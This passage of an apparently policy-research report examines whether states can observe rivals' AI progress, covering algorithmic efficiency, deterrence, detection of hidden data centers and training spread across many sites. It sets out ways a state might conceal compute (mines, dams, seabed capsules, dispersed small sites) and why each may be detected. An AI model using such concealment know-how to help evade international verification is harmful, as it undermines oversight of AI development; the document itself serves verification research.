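| Ho and colleagues, high end | 5.3 | 2.8 million H100e |
| Scher | 60 | 360 million H100e |

Scher's figure is a poor guide to progress at the frontier because a developer following others can use their published methods and distillation. It is more relevant to a government asking how soon a rival with few chips could match an existing capability. Even without Scher's figure, the table's highest estimate for two years is more than eight times its lowest, a much wider range than the usual error in estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment.

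A single value of k is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that some of the most important improvements save far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A state with large data centers may therefore gain more from the same discovery than a state with small ones.

These estimates all predate METR's assessment, and Anthropic redacted the more recent ones that METR saw. A rough calculation shows how much they may have changed. It assumes that test scores rise with the logarithm of training compute multiplied by efficiency, and that training compute grows fourfold a year. If efficiency triples each year (k = 3), the product grows 12-fold a year. For scores to rise twice as fast, the product would have to grow 12² = 144-fold a year, which would require a k of 36 if compute growth stayed the same. At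 METR's lower estimate of 1.4 times the old pace, k would be about 8. The calculation may overstate the rise in k, since developers can raise scores in ways that this relationship doesn't capture. But in all three cases, a rival watching data centers would see the same fourfold growth in compute.

The problem is smaller when comparing two countries. If both have the same k, it cancels out and the ratio of their compute is still a fair guide. If one has a k of 4 and the other a k of 3, the first gains an extra factor of (4 ÷ 3)² ≈ 1.8 in two years. Many algorithms also spread through papers, staff and released models, which keeps such differences from lasting. Secret methods that work only inside one lab would worry its rivals much more.

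### Whether deterrence can rest on observation

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states can deter each other from trying to dominate the world with AI, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state would have little reason to try because it would expect rivals to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centers. For this to work, rivals have to notice a dangerous project before it succeeds.

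The best argument that a rival would notice a project of this kind is that it needs very large data centers and many people. The buildings are hard to hide, and a rival can recruit employees or break into a company's computers. METR's assessment gives this argument some support. The most revealing information at Anthropic was in test scores, training metrics and an internal version of a report. A spy who copied those files could have learned much of what METR learned without observing any data centers.

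Jason Ross Arnold (2025) argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the signs of a rival's progress are too ambiguous to support deterrence. Foreign analysts cannot detect algorithmic breakthroughs by watching chips and data centers, and a project could advance faster than they can interpret the evidence. A state could miss a real danger, or mistake ordinary research for one and attack it.

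False alarms would be a problem even for very good analysts. Suppose a government assesses ten foreign labs every month, or 120 assessments a year, and wrongly identifies a dangerous project 1 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.99¹²⁰, or about 70 percent. The government would presumably seek more evidence before attacking, but gathering it takes time.

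*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that deterrence can tolerate some uncertainty about what rivals know and exactly where they draw the line. This is a fair point about deterrence in general, because a developer that thinks it has even a moderate chance of being caught may hold back if the punishment is severe enough. But uncertainty also affects countries that haven't crossed the line, and if they expect to be attacked either way, they have less reason to hold back.

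The evidence from 2026 mostly favors Arnold on what rivals can observe. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could narrow its estimate only to between 1.3 and 3 times the old pace. METR also found no sudden switch to AI systems doing AI research by themselves, the development that especially concerns Hendrycks and colleagues. People at Anthropic still did the most important work, with increasing help from AI, and staff saw only early signs of AI contributing more independently. A rival looking for the moment when AI takes over the research may find no clear event to detect.

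Public information also arrived late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, but it was not published until November 5, almost four months later. If Anthropic was advancing at twice its earlier pace, it made as much progress in that time as it would previously have made in more than seven months. A rival that waited for public reports could not have acted in time on a threshold like this, though one with a source inside the company could have known sooner.

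Supporters of deterrence could respond by choosing a threshold that is easier to observe. Abecassis (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues in *Refining MAIM* for intervening earlier, before AI can take over the research. A limit on the compute in one place would be the easiest to check from outside, and Tadepalli's argument suggests it would also slow research. But better algorithms would make any fixed limit steadily less effective. If k is 3, a limit of 900,000 H100e would have to fall to 100,000 within two years to keep the same capability out of reach.

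## How large a hidden data center could be

A limit on the compute in one place fails if a rival has a large data center that nobody has found. Finding such a site is a different task from measuring a known one. Epoch AI's power estimates are fairly accurate for buildings that its researchers have found, but a site that a search misses is counted as having no compute.

### Searching satellite images automatically

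In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, built software to recognize data centers in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that it detected every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts.

The perfect score above 10 megawatts is hard to interpret because Koopmanschap and Barten do not say how many sites that size were in the sample. At 95 percent confidence, the true detection rate would be at least 86 percent if there were 20 sites, and at least 97 percent if there were 100. Clymer also had to test the software on data centers he already knew about, so the result is little evidence of how well it would detect disguised buildings.

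Koopmanschap and Barten don't give a false alarm rate either, and in a search of a whole country it matters at least as much. Suppose a country has a million buildings large enough for 10 megawatts of AI chips, and one of them is a hidden data center. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the software would wrongly flag about 10,000 buildings. At 0.1 percent it would wrongly flag about 1,000, and at 0.01 percent about 100.

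An intelligence agency could review even 10,000 candidates by hand. One interpreter spending half an hour on each would need 5,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and an agency has many interpreters. But an interpreter sees the same roof as the software did and may also be unable to tell what is under it. A second method, such as thermal imaging, would shorten the list only if its mistakes were different from those of the first, and many buildings that look like data centers from above also give off a lot of heat.

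The software would also correctly flag ordinary data centers. China had 633 large ones in 2023, according to Hanso. By mid-2024 it had built or announced more than 250 data centers for AI, according to a Chinese research institute cited in Strider's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025). Images of a building will not reveal that its owner declared it as a cloud data center but secretly trains models there.

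Processing the images is a large job in itself. When Development Seed, a mapping company, searched for high-voltage towers for the World Bank, it had to process tens of millions of images per country, at about half a meter per pixel. A search for data centers could save work by following the power lines, since a 100-megawatt site normally needs a high-voltage connection, but it would miss any site that generates its own electricity.

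### What gives a site away at each size

Koopmanschap and Barten compared sites of different sizes with the ordinary buildings around them. They assume about one kilowatt per H100e, or 100 megawatts for 100,000, which is slightly low. Scher and Thiergart estimate about 130 megawatts for 100,000 H100s. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser allow 150 to 200 megawatts for a cluster of that size, including its network, in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026).

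| Compute | Electricity | Likely cooling | What it could pass for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 130–200 MW | Large cooling towers or rows of chillers | A large factory or bitcoin mine |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | A paper mill or a university campus |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | A hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

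The best clue to a hidden data center with 10,000 H100e is cooling equipment that looks too large for its building. The chips fit in about 2,000 square meters but need the cooling equipment that a much larger building would normally have. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building stands out. The clue disappears if the owner puts the chips in a large building or, like Amazon, uses a cooling system with no obvious fans outside.

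A site with 1,000 H100e doesn't need cooling towers, which make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. Its chillers are long boxes on the roof or beside the building, like those of a hospital. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-meter container and uses a type of air conditioner found on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

Electricity records would show a high load that hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, chip factories and bitcoin mines have similar loads. The US Energy Information Administration identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each. From its electricity use alone, a data center with tens of thousands of H100e could be mistaken for an average American mine.

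Other methods mostly help confirm a suspicion. Aircraft can capture more detail than satellites, but the rival can close its airspace. Sensors that pick up vibration from pumps and fans could reveal an underground site, but someone has to place them nearby. Intercepting internet traffic is unlikely to help much, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the data center.

The 10-megawatt threshold limits power, so how much compute fits under it depends on how efficient the chips are. At the efficiency of Huawei's buildings in Horinger, 10 megawatts supports about 4,800 H100e. At the efficiency Epoch AI projects for Google's Omaha site in late 2028, it would support about 23,000. Restricting a rival to less efficient chips therefore also makes its data centers easier to find, because they need more power for the same compute.

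Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most sites of 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is hiding them. They think that hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e cannot be ruled out. They acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from Clymer's analysis alone and that deliberate concealment needs much more study. The figure of 100,000 is better read as an informed judgment, since no comparable test supports it. An intelligence agency might detect considerably more than open research can, but a determined state might also hide more.

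The public record can miss sites near the top of that range even when nobody hides them. Epoch AI is more likely to miss a site below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. With recent Nvidia chips, 100 megawatts can support roughly 100,000 H100 equivalents.

### Chips without a known owner

An analyst can also look for hidden data centers by counting chips. Koopmanschap and Barten take their figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that owned them:

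20.2 million − 15.7 million = 4.5 million untraced chips

Unspecified Chinese owners held about 1.12 million of these, and others, including many smaller companies, held 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of the combined 4.5 million. That would leave around a million, which they use as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

The bound has grown since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia and Huawei together to make 7.4 million chips in 2026, or about 24 million H100e. The earlier untraced remainder was a million out of 20.2 million, or 5 percent. If the same share of the new chips goes untraced, the remainder will grow by 370,000 chips, or about 1.2 million H100e. That increase is more than ten times the size of the largest site that Koopmanschap and Barten think a state might hide.

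Most of the remaining chips are probably harmless, and a state that wanted them all in one place would have to collect them from thousands of small server rooms. But the bound could also be too low, because analysts can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. A government that controls its companies could fill a hidden site with chips that analysts had already traced to those companies. Smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimates at roughly 660,000 H100e through 2025, may be recorded under the wrong owner or none.

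Estimates of China's total number of AI chips differ widely. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million by the end of 2025, four times the 1.12 million above. CSIS may have counted many weaker chips. But the two estimates differ by about 3.5 million chips, so subtracting known chips from either one can't show whether a few hundred thousand are missing.

A count of sites gives a similar result. China's official total for June 2026 leaves about 2 million H100e outside Horinger and Ulanqab, enough to fill 20 sites of 100,000 each. But Chinese companies visibly use much of this compute to serve customers. A hidden site with 500,000 H100e would take almost a quarter of the national total, and the companies that lost those chips would probably have to raise prices, limit their services or rent more compute abroad.

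The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (an 80 percent interval) to a secret project without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This assumes China began a year before the two countries agreed to delay superintelligence. The group made the estimate for *AI 2040*, its scenario for such an agreement, which it calls a recommendation rather than a prediction. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median as 1.5 million H100 equivalents, which implies a world total of more than 100 million.

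The world's AI chips need roughly 34 gigawatts today. The same shares of that power would be 34 to 480 megawatts, if the diverted chips were of average efficiency. The top of that range is well above what Koopmanschap and Barten's 100,000 H100e would need, but it covers all the diverted chips, which China could spread over many buildings. The group says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the modeling remains very uncertain.

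Even a correct count needs interpretation. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* points out that someone has to decide whether an anomaly in the figures is an accounting error or a sign of a covert project. An official who expects cheating and one who wants to preserve an agreement could reach opposite conclusions about the same 50,000 missing chips.

### Ordinary buildings, mines and dams

Teague and colleagues think an ordinary industrial building is the easiest place to hide a data center. Chips can arrive in normal shipments, people coming and going don't attract attention, and there is little unusual construction to notice. A running data center still uses electricity and gives off heat, so such a site may be easier to detect once it is operating than while it is being prepared.

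Putting a data center in an old mine or a newly dug cavern hides the building itself. Workers can still reach the machines to repair them, and the owner can present the digging as mining or civil engineering. Scher and Thiergart warn that methods for detecting underground construction may not distinguish a data center from other tunnels. China and other large countries dig many tunnels, so finding one would be weak evidence of a hidden data center.

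Rock can't absorb the heat for long. In one year, 150 megawatts would warm about 100 million cubic meters of rock, a cube nearly 500 meters on each side, by 20 degrees Celsius. Heat also spreads through rock too slowly to warm that volume evenly. The operator therefore has to bring the heat to the surface and release it into air or water, where an observer might detect it.

The site could avoid the public grid by generating its own electricity. Scher and Thiergart note that reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, enough for 100,000 H100s. But a power plant that turns a third of its energy into electricity would give off 300 megawatts of waste heat while supplying 150 megawatts of power, so the site would release three times as much heat as the computers alone. A gas plant would also need a steady supply of fuel.

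A hydroelectric dam provides electricity and cold water in one place, without fuel. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, *AI 2040* includes a covert Chinese program under a dam and explains why it would probably fail. An observer who could estimate a dam's output from the water flowing through it might notice if 150 megawatts never reached the grid. At a very large dam, however, that amount could be smaller than the error in the estimate.

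### Under the sea

Companies have put small data centers on the seabed. Microsoft sank a steel cylinder with 864 servers off Orkney, Scotland, in 2018 and raised it two years later. Less than 1 percent of the servers had failed, about an eighth of the rate on land, but Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial data center modules off Hainan and added one with about 400 servers in February 2025.

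These underwater capsules are tiny by AI standards. Microsoft's cylinder used 240 kilowatts, so 150 megawatts would take more than 600 of them. Teague and colleagues calculate that a site with 100,000 H100e would need 75 to 100 capsules if each used 2 megawatts. Outsiders have not verified any fully submerged capsule that large. Power and cooling would not be serious obstacles, since existing undersea cables carry far more electricity than such a site would need and the sea would remove the heat.

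Repairs are the main difficulty. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 H100s would have about one every half hour. Software can deal with many of these, but technicians often have to clean or replug an optical connection by hand, which they can't do in a sealed capsule. An operator could install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays. Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only for a wealthy state that cares more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

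They expect that satellites would struggle to see the heat of a working site. A simple estimate of the warming is:

temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the site × depth of mixing)

For 200 megawatts, a site 100 meters wide, a slow current of 0.17 meters per second and mixing through 10 meters of water, this gives:

200 MW ÷ (4 MJ/m³·°C × 0.17 m/s × 100 m × 10 m) ≈ 0.3 °C

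Coastal currents are usually faster than this, and sea surface temperature naturally varies by 0.3 to 0.5 degrees even in calmer regions. In a lake or sheltered inlet, where the water hardly moves, the same method gives a rise of 0.7 to 2.4 degrees for 150 megawatts, which a satellite would have a much better chance of detecting.

Underwater microphones might pick up the hum of the transformers, but probably only within 5 to 20 kilometers. A country's territorial sea extends 22 kilometers from its coast, so a foreign navy would have to place the microphones inside those waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency. The estimate of how loud the site would be is uncertain by 15 decibels in either direction, a factor of about 30 in sound power.

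Construction would be much easier to notice. About 60 ships can lay undersea cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Making the capsules takes skills similar to those for building full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can do. Satellites can watch the shipyards and follow the ships, even with their transponders off. But China has both the yards and the ships, and a cable for a hidden site could look like one for an offshore wind farm. Frequent repair visits would then be the best remaining clue. Teague and colleagues rate the sea as a much less likely hiding place than a mine or an ordinary factory building.

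### Beijing Military City

Speculation about a real hidden site has centered on Beijing Military City, a heavily guarded complex under construction in southwest Beijing. The Financial Times reported that it covers about 1,500 acres, ten times the area of the Pentagon, and shows signs of underground construction. Webster argues in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that the complex could conceal a data center for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

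The size, the security and the signs of digging come from reporting, but the data center is a guess. Webster argues that a military command center would explain the guards and the tunnels, that the site has room to expand, and that nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat. In a preliminary review that he describes as non-specialist, he found no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, though he adds that a secret program would try to hide such evidence.

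That last argument applies equally to any guarded building site in China, so it can't raise the probability for this one. The area isn't informative either. At 2,000 square meters for every 10,000 H100e, a site with 100,000 would need about 5 acres, and China has many places with that much room. The lake could make detection easier, because Teague and colleagues' calculation suggests that still water warms noticeably. An intelligence agency could test Webster's idea by looking for a power supply of 100 megawatts or more, pipes to the lake and unusually warm water. A command center also needs electricity and cooling, but probably much less.

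### Workers and suppliers

People have often revealed what images could not, as the defectors from Tomsk and Iraq did. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says a secret project is most likely to leak through the people inside it, and notes that the Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak. A data center needs far fewer. If 3,000 people worked on one, as at Abilene, and each independently had a 0.1 percent chance of telling a foreign government about it within a year, there would be a 95 percent chance that at least one of them would. If the chance per person were 0.01 percent, that would fall to 26 percent.

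Most construction workers would know only that they were building a large hall with a lot of cooling. The engineers who install the chips would know more, but there are fewer of them. A state can use military staff, restrict their travel and punish leaks severely. Small sites also carry less risk of leaks because fewer people work on them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that data centers contain many specialized components besides chips, and that the suppliers' public statements and private records could also reveal a hidden site. An order for enough chillers and transformers for a 100-megawatt data center, with no known project to receive them, would be a good lead. Tracking suppliers works less well against China, which makes much of this equipment itself.

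A security report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* argues that longer waits for foreign customers buying Chinese generators and transformers would be an indirect sign that China was quietly diverting the equipment to its own data centers. But a worldwide construction boom also lengthens waits, as would an ordinary trade dispute. Delays would be more informative if Chinese factories were exporting less while producing as much as before, and China's known projects could not explain the difference.

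These sources work best together. A tip from a worker can narrow the search from a million buildings to a few dozen, and satellite images can then show which of them has the cooling a data center needs. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop and use ways to monitor AI compute without a rival's cooperation.

### What a hidden site could do

A site with 100,000 H100e would have less than a tenth of the compute of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, but it would have matched the largest in the world in mid-2024. If its chips ran at a third of their peak 16-bit speed, as DeepSeek's did, it could repeat all of Grok 4's training in about six months. A site with 10,000 H100e would need almost five years to do that, but it could repeat the final training run of DeepSeek's V3 in 12 days.

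A hidden site of this size is therefore unlikely to produce the world's best model on its own. It could reproduce what the leaders did a year or two earlier, or run a stolen model for many users. A state might also link several hidden sites, but MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* says such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret under the international agreement MIRI proposes.

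The site would also fall further behind the largest data centers each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. If the owner kept replacing the chips but could not risk using more power, the site's compute would grow at that rate, while the largest known site's compute has been growing almost fourfold a year. In two years, the hidden site's compute as a share of the largest site's would fall to about a sixth of what it had been. But if algorithms also became three times as efficient each year, the hidden site's ability to reproduce a given model would grow about 23-fold over the same period.

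## Training spread across many sites

A rival could try to avoid building one large, visible data center by dividing a training run among many small ones. Companies already train models across several sites, and newer methods let distant sites work together over fairly slow connections. But the rival would still need at least as many chips and as much electricity as it would at a single site, and probably more, because the methods that send the least data between sites also waste some computing power.

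*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large companies that link their own data centers from communities of volunteers that train models over the internet. A secret state program would have the money and chips of a large company but might want sites as small as the volunteers', so evidence from both groups is relevant.

### Why training needs fast links

Ordinary training needs fast links because the chips exchange results at every step, which also makes their power use rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Each group of chips has its own copy of the model, and the groups keep the copies identical by averaging their small corrections to every parameter. Connections inside a data center are fast enough to keep this exchange short, but sending the corrections between data centers can take much longer than calculating them.

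DeepSeek's V3 is a useful example because its training is so well documented. It has 671 billion parameters in total. If two sites shared the training and each correction took 16 bits, each site would have to send this much data at every step:

671 billion × 16 bits ≈ 10.7 trillion bits

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that V3's training took about 235,000 steps, or one every 21 seconds over 57 days. A business internet connection of 10 gigabits per second (Gbps) would need almost 18 minutes to send the corrections from one step, so the whole run would take about eight years.

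### Working alone for hundreds of steps

Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method called DiLoCo in 2023 to reduce this traffic. Each site trains alone for many steps on its own data, then calculates how its copy of the model has changed since the last exchange. The sites average these changes and use the result to update the last shared model, adding momentum from earlier exchanges. Every site then resumes training from the new shared model.

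V3's two sites would need only 470 exchanges if they made one every 500 steps. The table shows how much time these exchanges would add to the 57-day run if both sites paused training during each one.

| Link speed | Exchange at every step | Exchange every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbps | 80 years | 58 days |
| 10 Gbps | 8 years | 6 days |
| 100 Gbps | 10 months | 14 hours |
| 1,000 Gbps | 1 month | 1.4 hours |

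Later versions send the model in pieces while the chips keep working, so the transfer need not slow training. Sending 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones cuts the traffic to a quarter. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) found that this increased a small model's error by only 0.09 percent, but with 2-bit numbers the error rose by 32 percent.

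When each site trains its own copy of the model separately, the copies drift apart and the model learns less from the same computation. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. Extending that trend, it estimates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single site. On the same trend, 100 sites would need about 2.5 times as much.

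Google's newer results are better. Douillard and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on eight separate groups of chips. It scored 68.0 on text tests, compared with 67.8 for ordinary training, but did slightly worse than ordinary training on image tests. But the groups exchanged each part of the model every 24 steps instead of every 500. A smaller model did slightly worse with sixteen groups, and neither experiment tested a hundred sites.

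Memory also limits how small a site can be. Each site needs room for a full copy of the model, plus the data that training keeps on each parameter, which takes up roughly twice as much space as the model. For V3 at 16 bits per number, the total is about 4 terabytes, or all the memory of 50 H800 chips. Developers can avoid this limit by splitting the model among the sites. The company Pluralis has trained a model this way, but it had only 8 billion parameters.

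### Volunteers on the internet

The American company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet in 2024. It used 30 clusters of eight chips each, with up to 14 online at once, according to *I can do it with a distributed heart*. The clusters worked independently for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent 7 minutes exchanging results, so they were computing 84 percent of the time. The run took about 6 × 10²² operations, roughly a fiftieth of V3's. Prime Intellect specializes in distributed training, but it trained the later and larger INTELLECT-3 centrally.

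As of December 2025, the largest active network Epoch AI could find was Templar, which was training a model with 72 billion parameters. It performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, 1/300 of what a leading data center could perform but slightly more than DeepSeek got from the 2,048 chips it used to train V3. At that rate, Templar could perform as many operations as V3's final training run in about six weeks, though its model would learn less from them.

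The compute used in such projects has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for the largest training runs. If both trends continued, volunteers would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, because volunteers are unlikely to gather enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. At that rate, 100 days of computing would be enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4, but not one of today's leading models.

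This limit applies much less to a state, since a government that controls its companies doesn't have to persuade thousands of strangers to lend their computers. Epoch AI thinks slow connections alone probably won't prevent much larger training runs, so a state's main limit would be the number of chips it could spare.

### Companies' links between data centers

Large companies have mostly built faster links instead. According to Glenn K. Lockwood's *Multicluster training*, Google trained its first Gemini models across several sites that exchanged results at every step, and OpenAI has confirmed that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Microsoft says the network between its AI data centers can carry up to 400 terabits per second. One percent of that capacity could send V3's corrections in under three seconds. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a model with 340 billion parameters,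 using two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out how far this approach could go. Its hypothetical run uses 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as V3, and each step takes about 5 seconds. The links between neighboring sites carry 6 petabits (6,000 terabits) per second:

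72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 0.19 seconds

Signals need another 0.02 seconds to travel around the network, so exchanges would add at most 5 percent to the training time. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

A company can spread even ordinary training over thousands of kilometers if it pays for enough fiber. But the sites in this design have 300 to 800 megawatts each, and satellites could easily see them. Companies would split a run this way to get enough electricity, and Epoch AI expects them to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get the power. It notes that using more than a thousand sites would bring little benefit, "except perhaps for concealing them".

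Google has also tested training over slow links between its own sites. For *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Douillard and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 billion parameters on eight groups of chips around the United States. The groups were connected at only 2 to 5 Gbps, which existing links between data centers can usually provide. The run was about as fast as the same method in one data center. Ordinary training over the same links was more than ten times slower, but the researchers call that comparison "somewhat contrived" because a company planning a large run would reserve more bandwidth.

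This is the best public evidence that distant sites can train a model together without special fiber. But V3 has 56 times as many parameters as the model in this test, so training a model that large would require sites to send 56 times as much data in each exchange.

Google has reasons unrelated to secrecy to develop the method. In a simulation with 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, ordinary training did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for training split across eight loosely connected groups. The method also worked with a mixture of older and newer chips. If it becomes standard, a state could adopt it without inventing much, and an analyst would have less reason to exclude old chips when estimating a rival's training capacity.

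### China's Future Network Test Facility

China has built a national research network, the Future Network Test Facility (CENI), that is often mentioned as a way to combine its data centers. It connects 40 cities. The State Council put it on a list of major science projects in 2013, and full construction began in 2020, according to 河套网's *Future Network Testing Facility Project* (2021). It began regular operation on December 3, 2025, after passing a national review.

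Science and Technology Daily's *我国信息通信领域首个国家重大科技基础设施投运* (2025), a Chinese newspaper article on the network's opening, reports that data centers combined across 2,000 kilometers can reach 98 percent of the efficiency of a single data center with the same computing power. It does not give the model, the number of chips or the number of sites behind that figure. The network reaches 40 cities, but that is not evidence that anyone has trained a model across 40 sites.

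The report's most detailed measurements are of data transfer. In the main demonstration, the network moved 72 terabytes of telescope data between two universities in about 1.6 hours, roughly 100 Gbps. The report compares this with 699 days over the ordinary internet, which implies a connection of less than 10 megabits per second, slower than many homes have. Tom's Hardware's *China switches on CENI research network with 72TB transfer test across 1000km* also describes the early demonstrations as mainly about moving data and controlling traffic.

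In a test with competing traffic, which is more relevant to training, a reserved channel kept its speed of 50 Gbps, while an ordinary one fell from 42 Gbps to less than 1 Gbps. The project's head, Liu Yunjie, said each training step for a model with about 100 billion parameters takes 16 seconds on the network, and over 20 seconds longer with competing traffic and no reserved channel. He said full training would need more than 500,000 steps, which would take about three months at 16 seconds each. The report does not mention anyone completing such a run.

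The 98 percent figure would be hard to achieve if the sites exchanged corrections at every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the corrections would amount to 1.6 trillion bits. Sending them at 100 Gbps would take 16 seconds, which is as long as the whole step. The engineers must have used much faster links, exchanged corrections less often or divided the work differently.

*AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书* (周, 孙 and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories and a network research institute in Jiangsu, describes one way to divide training among sites. Each site handles different layers of the model and passes on only the intermediate results, which requires tens of gigabits per second. The chips keep calculating during the transfer. If the facility used this method, the 98 percent figure is believable for two or three sites, but it would be little evidence of how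 well training would work across a hundred.

周 and colleagues mainly want to help ordinary companies adapt existing models, which they say usually takes dozens of chips. They expect developers of the largest models to use at most three sites, preferably in the same city and with the same type of chip. They complain that Chinese organizations announce long-distance training results but disclose few details.

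Their work could still matter for estimates of China's capacity. They describe the country's advanced AI chips as scarce, of many types and scattered among many owners. If a network allowed these chips to be used together, China could train larger models than the number of its big clusters suggests.

But China seems to be moving toward larger installations. CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports an official finding that the country's computing infrastructure became "increasingly concentrated and efficient" in 2025. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major Chinese vendor at an AI conference in July 2026 showed "supernodes", which join many chips into one tightly connected machine.

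### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from scored attempts at a problem, works much better over slow links than pre-training does. Most of the work is generating the attempts. The sites that do this need only an occasional new copy of the model, and they send back text, which takes far less data than corrections to every parameter. They can also use a copy that is two to five updates old, so they don't have to stop while a new one arrives.

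Prime Intellect showed with INTELLECT-2 that training can be spread across many sites. More than 800 machines or clusters generated attempts at training problems, using four times as much compute as the machines that updated the model. The model had 32 billion parameters, so a 16-bit copy was about 512 billion bits, which a 1 Gbps connection can deliver in under nine minutes.

At the same ratio, a program with 100,000 chips could spread 80,000 of them over small sites and keep 20,000 at one central site. Satellites could still find a site that large if nobody disguised it, but an observer who measured only that site would underestimate the program's size by a factor of five.

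INTELLECT-2 started from an existing model, QwQ-32B, so it doesn't show that small sites could also do the pre-training. To use this approach, a state would first have to pre-train its own model, steal one or download an open one. But Epoch AI expects much of the compute in future large runs to go to reinforcement learning and generating training data, so the share of AI development that is easy to spread across sites is likely to grow.

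### What dispersal leaves visible

If a state spread 100,000 H100e over 100 sites, each site would be well below the size that satellites can reliably recognize. But the state would still need 130 to 200 megawatts in total, and someone would have to make or smuggle all the chips. Records of chip production and imports would show the same quantities as for a single site.

More sites also give an observer more chances to find one. If a search had a 2 percent chance of finding each of 100 sites, independently of the others, it would have an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. But that site would contain only 1 percent of the computing power, and it might look like an ordinary server room. The observer would need documents, contracts or people to connect it with the others.

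If a state spread training across many sites, more people would probably know about the program. If 200 people at one large site knew its purpose, and each had a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it within a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 18 percent. With 100 small sites and 20 such people at each, that chance would rise to 86 percent. The increase would be smaller if most of the staff didn't know what the chips were doing.

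How much an observer can learn from the network depends on the training method. Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design needs about 120 pairs of fibers between neighboring sites, and digging the trenches would leave visible traces and, in many countries, require permits. With an exchange every 500 steps, the two V3 sites would each send 10.7 trillion bits about every three hours, an average of 1 Gbps. The CENI demonstration moved as much data in 1.6 hours as one V3 site would send in 54 such exchanges. The V3 sites' traffic would be hard to notice, and encryption would hide its content. Each site's power use would still rise and fall with the rhythm of training, but an observer would need a meter at the site to detect it.

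### Chips as the remaining limit

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training over slow links will make limits on compute harder to enforce, because a rival can split the same computing power among smaller sites. That is a serious problem for any government that relies mainly on satellite images. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that there is less reason to worry for now, and the loss of efficiency gives that view some support.

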